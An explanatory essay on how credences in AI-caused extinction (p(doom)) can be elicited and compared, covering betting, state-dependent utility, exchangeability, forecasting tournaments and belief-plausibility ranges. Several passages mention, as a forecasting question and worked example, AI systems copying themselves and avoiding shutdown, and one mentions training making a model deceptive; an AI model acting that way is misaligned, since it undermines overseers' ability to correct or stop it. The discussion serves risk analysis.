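Caplan is applying Ramsey's standard of willingness to act. His criticism has some force against a person who is nearly certain of doom and can borrow cheaply. But not everyone can get a loan, and someone with a credence of 20% still sees an 80% chance of having to repay it. Colbourn had made a similar bet in 2024. The other party gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of advanced AI, and Colbourn would owe €20,000, plus inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He said that banks would not lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he mainly wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. His willingness to bet is some evidence that he is sincere, but the odds do not measure his credence, because he was also paying for publicity.

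*Bets on an Extreme Future* describes more indirect schemes. People could bet on how others will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Hanson has also suggested a market in tickets to a survival shelter. Ticket prices would rise as disaster seemed more likely, and ticket holders would be alive to benefit, but the prices would reflect only disasters that people in the shelter could survive.

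### The devastated husband

Paying the pessimist in advance avoids the question of what a prize is worth after the event. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all relied on prizes that a person receives if the event happens. Economists have long known that this method can fail when utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of a prize depends on which event has occurred. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines this problem through the case of Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, and asks a decision theorist to find it out by offering him bets.

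Mr Smith thinks his wife is 50% likely to die. If she did, he would be so devastated that no prize would matter to him. He will therefore choose a ticket that pays $1 if the operation succeeds over one that pays $100 if it fails. Take a bet that pays *x* dollars on success and *y* dollars on failure, and suppose that he values each dollar equally if she lives. The expected utility of the bet is

0.5*x* + 0.5*c*,

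where *c* is the fixed value of his life without her. The amount *y* does not appear. A man who was certain that the operation would succeed would value the same bet at *x*, and would rank every possible bet in exactly the same order as Mr Smith does. No bet could tell the two men apart.

For Mr Smith, his wife's death is a null event in Savage's sense. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, including the ones meant to stop the value of prizes from varying with events. A decision theorist who applies Savage's theorem to him must therefore give her death a probability of 0, as if he were certain she would survive the operation.

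Baccelli distinguishes two reasons an event can be null. It is cognitively null if the person thinks it will not happen, and conatively null if nothing they could receive in it matters to them. Savage treats every null event as cognitively null, but the person's choices are the same in both cases.

Extinction is conatively null for almost any bettor, meaning that the bettor doesn't care what a ticket pays if humanity dies out. Nobody would be left to spend or inherit the prize. Someone with a credence of 90% in extinction and someone with a credence of 1% would therefore both pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 million in that event. An observer who used Savage's method to infer their credences from their bets would put both at 0. Savage's answer to cases like Mr Smith's, where the value of money depends on whether an operation succeeds, was to describe the prizes more fully, for example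 as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". But his theory requires each prize to be available whatever happens, so it would then include an act that delivers "$50 and humanity has survived" even if humanity has died out.

Bets can still reveal how a person divides their credence among the outcomes in which people survive. Suppose someone assigns 20% to extinction, 20% to survival under a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and 60% to survival without a ban. If money is worth the same to them with or without a ban, their bets will imply probabilities of 0%, 25% and 75%. The last two figures have the same one-to-three ratio as the person's actual credences, but they are conditional on humanity surviving.

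Many definitions of p(doom) also include catastrophes that leave survivors. Bets on these misstate people's credences by less, but the error is harder to notice. Baccelli's downhearted husband would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much. His credence in her death is also 50%, but a dollar after her death is worth only half as much to him, so Savage's method gives a probability of one-third. If people with a credence of 20% in a catastrophe expected money to be worth half as much to them afterwards, their bets would imply 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If they expected it to be worth twice as much, because survivors would need it more, their bets would imply 33%. Someone who saw only the bets could not tell that either figure was wrong.

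Ramsey valued whole worlds instead of sums of money, but this does not remove the problem. His method assumes that a world where humanity is extinct can have any value on the scale, but for most people every such world is close to the bottom. Baccelli argues that methods like Ramsey's either cannot express the problem of state-dependent utility or have the problem themselves.

When people give time or money to prevent extinction, their choices reflect how likely they think it is multiplied by how bad they think it would be. Suppose two people would each give up at most 1 unit of utility for a policy that they think would halve the risk. One has a credence of 10% and regards extinction as a loss of 20 units, so halving the risk is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit. The other has a credence of 40% and regards extinction as a loss of 5 units, so halving the risk is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit. An economist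 can predict these choices from the product alone, but someone who wants to know the two people's credences has to separate the two factors.

### A wheel that decides the world's fate

One proposed way to separate a person's probabilities from their utilities is to make the fate of the world the prize. A genie offers to spin a wheel that brings doom with a known chance, *w*, and survival otherwise. The person can accept the spin or leave the world on its present course, and the value of *w* at which they are indifferent is meant to be their p(doom). In *State-dependent utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) similarly define hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. They prove that preferences among such acts can reveal how a person's utilities vary from state to state.

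The wheel works if there are only two outcomes. Let *D* be the utility of doom, *S* the utility of survival and *c* the person's true credence in doom. At the point of indifference, leaving the world alone and spinning the wheel have the same expected utility:

*cD* + (1 − *c*)*S* = *wD* + (1 − *w*)*S*.

Moving everything to one side gives (*c* − *w*)(*D* − *S*) = 0. Since doom and survival are not equally good, *D* − *S* is not zero, so *w* must equal *c*. This holds however bad the person thinks doom would be, and even if they don't care about any prize after it.

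Survival, however, could include anything from widespread prosperity to a lasting dictatorship, so the genie's winning world may be better or worse than the survival people expect on the present course. Suppose that doom is worth 0, a win on the wheel is worth 100, and survival on the present course is worth 80 on average. Someone with a 10% credence in doom values the present course at 0.9 × 80 = 72. The spin is worth (1 − *w*) × 100, so this person is indifferent between the two when *w* is 28%. An observer would then report their p(doom) as 28% instead of 10%.

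The error can also go the other way. If a win meant a safe world without the benefits of advanced AI, it might be worth only 75, and the same person would be indifferent when (1 − *w*) × 75 = 72, at a *w* of 4%. Another problem is that a wheel that settles the world's whole fate replaces every danger, not just AI. Somebody who feared nuclear war more than AI might accept a high chance of doom on the wheel for that reason alone.

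The genie could correct for the first of these errors by offering a win worth exactly as much as average survival on the present course. He would need to know that the person values such survival at 80, which he could learn by asking whether they would trade a guarantee of it for a gamble with an 80% chance of the better world and a 20% chance of doom. But no real experimenter can guarantee survival, so the person could only state a preference, not make an actual choice.

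Baccelli finds the same feature in a method devised by the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. Mr Smith ranks lotteries with stated chances over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", so his own beliefs play no part. His rankings show how much he values each prize in each event. Comparing them with his ordinary bets separates belief from value and recovers the downhearted husband's credence of 50%. For the devastated husband, the method can show only that his wife's death is null because of what he cares about, and not because he thinks it impossible. His bets still contain no information about how likely he thinks her death is, because no prize matters to him in that event.

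The method also depends on comparisons that nobody could act on. Mr Smith surely prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed", but no one can offer him that choice, because one option guarantees that his wife survives and the other that she dies. Baccelli concludes that when people have no influence over an event, any complete solution to the problem must use preferences that go beyond possible choices. For extinction, an observer who wants a number must rely at least partly on what people say they would prefer, whereas Ramsey had hoped to rely on action alone.

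## Evidence, disagreement and unlisted possibilities

Even people who state their credences in extinction honestly give very different ones. Coherence cannot settle who is right. De Finetti thought that people who start with very different credences will come to agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence, and he worked out conditions under which this happens.

### Learning from repeated trials

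De Finetti's main condition was exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the results in a series of trials makes no difference to the series' probability. Someone tossing a drawing pin might think "up, up, down" exactly as probable as "down, up, up", and likewise for any reordering of a longer series. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, explain that de Finetti used this judgement to express the idea of observing something repeatedly under the same conditions.

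He proved that if a person judges an unlimited series of trials exchangeable, their probability for any particular sequence of *n* trials in which the event happens *s* times is

∫₀¹ *t*ˢ(1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻ˢ d*F*(*t*).

The formula fits someone who thinks the pin has a fixed but unknown long-run frequency *t* of landing point up, and who spreads their credence over the possible values of *t* according to *F*. De Finetti could therefore hold that all probabilities are personal and still explain why people talk about the pin's "unknown probability".

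Suppose two people watch the same trials. Before the first one, Ann has a credence of 50% that the event will happen and Bob has a credence of 1%. Their spreads over *t* are the ones that statisticians call Beta(1,1) and Beta(1,99). Someone who starts with Beta(*a*,*b*) and sees *s* events in *n* trials has a credence in the event on the next trial of

(*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*),

as if they had already seen *a* events and *b* failures before they began. After one event in 10 trials, Ann is at 2/12, or 16.7%, and Bob is at 2/110, or 1.8%. After 100 events in 1,000 trials, Ann is at 101/1,002, or 10.1%, and Bob is at 101/1,100, or 9.2%. They now almost agree, and their credences are close to the observed frequency of 10%.

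We have no such series for extinction. We could treat each past year as a trial, but only survivors can do the counting, so they will always find no extinctions. Also, someone who thinks AI will be more dangerous in 2035 than it was in 2015 does not consider the years exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem therefore gives people who disagree about AI no reason to expect their estimates to converge.

### Forecasters who discussed their disagreement

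People can exchange arguments about a probability even when they have no repeated trials to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much this changes their estimates in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's estimates much.

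The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study on AI alone in April and May 2023. According to its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" specialists. Over eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

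| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

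Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well, because each group could summarise the other's case accurately. Both groups also expected very capable AI this century. They differed more in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group recalled that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their medians do not show what experts in general think.

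The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that, on average, the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

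The forecasters' track records haven't settled whom to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups do seem to revise their forecasts in response to events when they can see progress on a question. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers that a newer panel gave in summer 2025 and in 2026. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI most likely to be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

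### Can the world correct a p(doom)?

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a probability is useful only if evidence can show it to be wrong. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. But a p(doom) of 30% is compatible with both survival and extinction. The essay accepts that estimates are useful when they come from superforecasters who have made hundreds of similar predictions, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. It proposes that researchers instead test narrower claims, such as whether a certain way of training a model makes it deceptive.

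The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on these estimates in a 2024 article, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. The Cosmos Institute points out that governments already prepare for pandemics without a headline probability. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which observed harms would make them do more.

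A Bayesian can reply that no single outcome refutes any probability except 0 and 1, so a ceasefire does not show that a forecast of 17% was wrong. An outcome can still be evidence against a forecast. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2030 a probability of 95% and another gives it 5%. If humanity survives, the first gave that outcome 5% and the second gave it 95%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by 19 to 1. But survival is strong evidence only against high forecasts with a date. For forecasts of 25% and 0.1% by 2100, it favours the lower one by 0.999/0.75, or about 1.3 to 1.

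Evidence that arrives earlier can also move a credence. Let *E* be the event that testers find AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. Suppose Ann gives *E* a probability of 0.4, and has a credence in doom of 0.2 if *E* happens and 0.05 if it does not. Her credence today is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Her p(doom) rises from 11% to 20% if *E* happens and falls to 5% if it does not. Either way, the evidence changes her estimate without a catastrophe having to occur.

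Bob may also start at 11% and give *E* a probability of 0.4, but expect such a discovery to frighten governments into action. If his credence in doom is 0.05 given *E* and 0.15 otherwise, his starting estimate is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11. When the testers report *E*, Ann's estimate rises to 20% and Bob's falls to 5%, so they now disagree. The testers can establish whether *E* happened, but not whether Ann or Bob was right about what it implies for extinction. The Cosmos Institute's objection is stronger against these conditional probabilities, for which there is still no series of cases to count, than against p(doom) as a whole.

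When someone revises a probability, little of the change may come from new evidence. In June 2025 a forum author published a p(doom) of 2.76%, later given as 3.38%, and a year afterwards raised it to 17.42%. The author had reached 3.38% by multiplying probabilities for a list of claims about AI, which gave 37.5%, and then reducing the result by 91%, mostly out of deference to superforecasters. A year of news raised the 37.5% to 42.22%, which would have given a final figure of only 3.8% with the old reduction. Nearly all of the rise came from a new method, a weighted average that gave 60% weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to the author's own 42.22%. The author admitted that the 60% was largely arbitrary.

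### Small worlds

Bayes' rule describes how to respond to new evidence within a model, but this author mostly changed the model itself. Savage's theory assumes that a person has already settled on a model, and he confined it to what he called small worlds. *Large Worlds* (Huttegger 2017) defines a small world as a situation whose structure a person fully knows. In a large world, the person does not know about or anticipate some relevant aspects of the situation.

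Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory where people cannot look before they leap. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected a person to ask what they would believe after receiving each piece of information they might receive. Their first answers would probably conflict, so they would adjust them until they were consistent, giving more weight to the judgements they trusted most. Only then would they have a prior, the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule starts from. They would have done the hard thinking before using Bayes' rule, which would only save them from having to remember all their answers.

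A game such as chess is a small world almost by definition, but science is not, since nobody could have expected Isaac Newton to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. Binmore concludes that when something happens that a person had never considered, they may reasonably rethink everything, and they need not follow Bayes' rule in doing so. He objects to the claim that Bayesian methods are the only rational way to decide in every situation, but he accepts them as a modelling tool and accepts priors that have worked well in similar problems.

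By this standard, AI futures are a large world, because they depend on inventions that nobody has made yet and on how companies and governments will react to them. Decision theorists call it "unawareness" when someone has not thought of a possibility at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely.

The usual reply is to add a catch-all possibility, labelled "something I have not thought of". Suppose someone has a credence of 5% in catastrophe by the routes they can list, 5% in catastrophe by some other route, and 90% in no catastrophe. These credences are coherent, and holding them is more honest than leaving the unlisted routes at zero. But to update them on new evidence, the person has to guess how likely that evidence would be if the danger were an unlisted one, because they have no description of the danger from which to work it out. Say an AI system passes a safety test, which the person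 thinks 90% likely if no catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if one of the listed routes is real. If a pass is also 30% likely given an unlisted danger, their total credence in catastrophe falls from 10% to 3.6%. If it is 90% likely, because the test could not detect such a danger, their credence falls only to 6.9%. They may also have overlooked ways in which things could turn out well, so unawareness alone does not show that a p(doom) is too low.

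Binmore proposes using lower and upper probabilities after a surprise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that companies will build advanced AI without an international treaty, and then learns of a new danger that could arise only in that case. Nothing in their old credences implies that the danger will arise, so its lower probability is 0. Its upper probability is 70%, because it cannot be more probable than the case it depends on. This range is very wide, but it follows from what the person had already thought through, whereas a single number would need a further guess.

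### Risks that depend on what people do

Even in a small world, a p(doom) averages over the ways people might respond to the danger. Suppose an adviser's credence in catastrophe is 5% under a strict policy and 20% under a lax one, and they think the government has a 60% chance of choosing the strict one. Their p(doom) is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. A citizen with almost no influence over the policy could use that figure to decide how much to save for old age.

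The government cannot use the 11% estimate to choose between the policies. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units and the strict policy itself causes a loss of 3, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 + 3 = 8 under the strict policy and 0.20 × 100 = 20 under the lax one. Someone who used 11% for both would calculate expected losses of 14 and 11 and recommend the lax policy. The mistake is to treat catastrophe as one of Savage's states, whose probabilities stay the same whichever act a person chooses. A suitable state would be something the policy cannot change, such as how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

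Forecasts are more useful when they are conditional on a scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first prompt governments to act, as Ann and Bob do.

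However, a law that slowed AI down would not necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Progress might be slow because the technology had proved difficult, and such a world could be safer for other reasons. A government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if it adopted that policy.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting ignorance separately. In his example, someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one face is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two faces are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, and the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance. Lohn also gives a probability of 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

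The figure of 1/3 depends on the hidden faces having stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. If each hidden face instead had an even chance of a star, the probability would be (1 + 1.5)/6, or about 42%. If the manufacturer puts exactly one star on every die, the probability is 1/6. Someone with a view about how manufacturers make dice can defend one of these answers, but the three visible faces do not determine which is right.

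For AI, Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. He calculates probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. A p(doom) of 25% could then come from an expert who claims no ignorance (0.25, 0.75 and 0) or from one who claims almost total ignorance (0.001, 0.003 and 0.996). Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study could have had the same certainty that a catastrophe will happen, 0.0005, and reached probabilities of 0.1% and 25% because they differed in how much evidence they saw against it. Nobody asked either group for these three numbers, so this is only a possibility.

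Combining experts' answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 0.32. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives 0.042. In that second case, another method, Yager's rule, counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn concedes that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

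A range of probabilities can also leave it unclear whether to act. Suppose a policy would remove the risk entirely but impose a loss of 3 units, and a catastrophe would impose a loss of 100, so the policy is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 3%. The expert who claims to know the odds, and puts them at 25%, favours it. For the expert with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, the policy is not worth adopting at the low end of the range but is well worth adopting at the high end. Binmore would average the two ends, but he allows more than one kind of average. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is about 50%, which clearly justifies the policy, while the geometric mean is 3.2%, which barely justifies it. Lohn aims to describe and communicate risk better, and he leaves the choice of such a rule open. He advises policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities,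 and also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.
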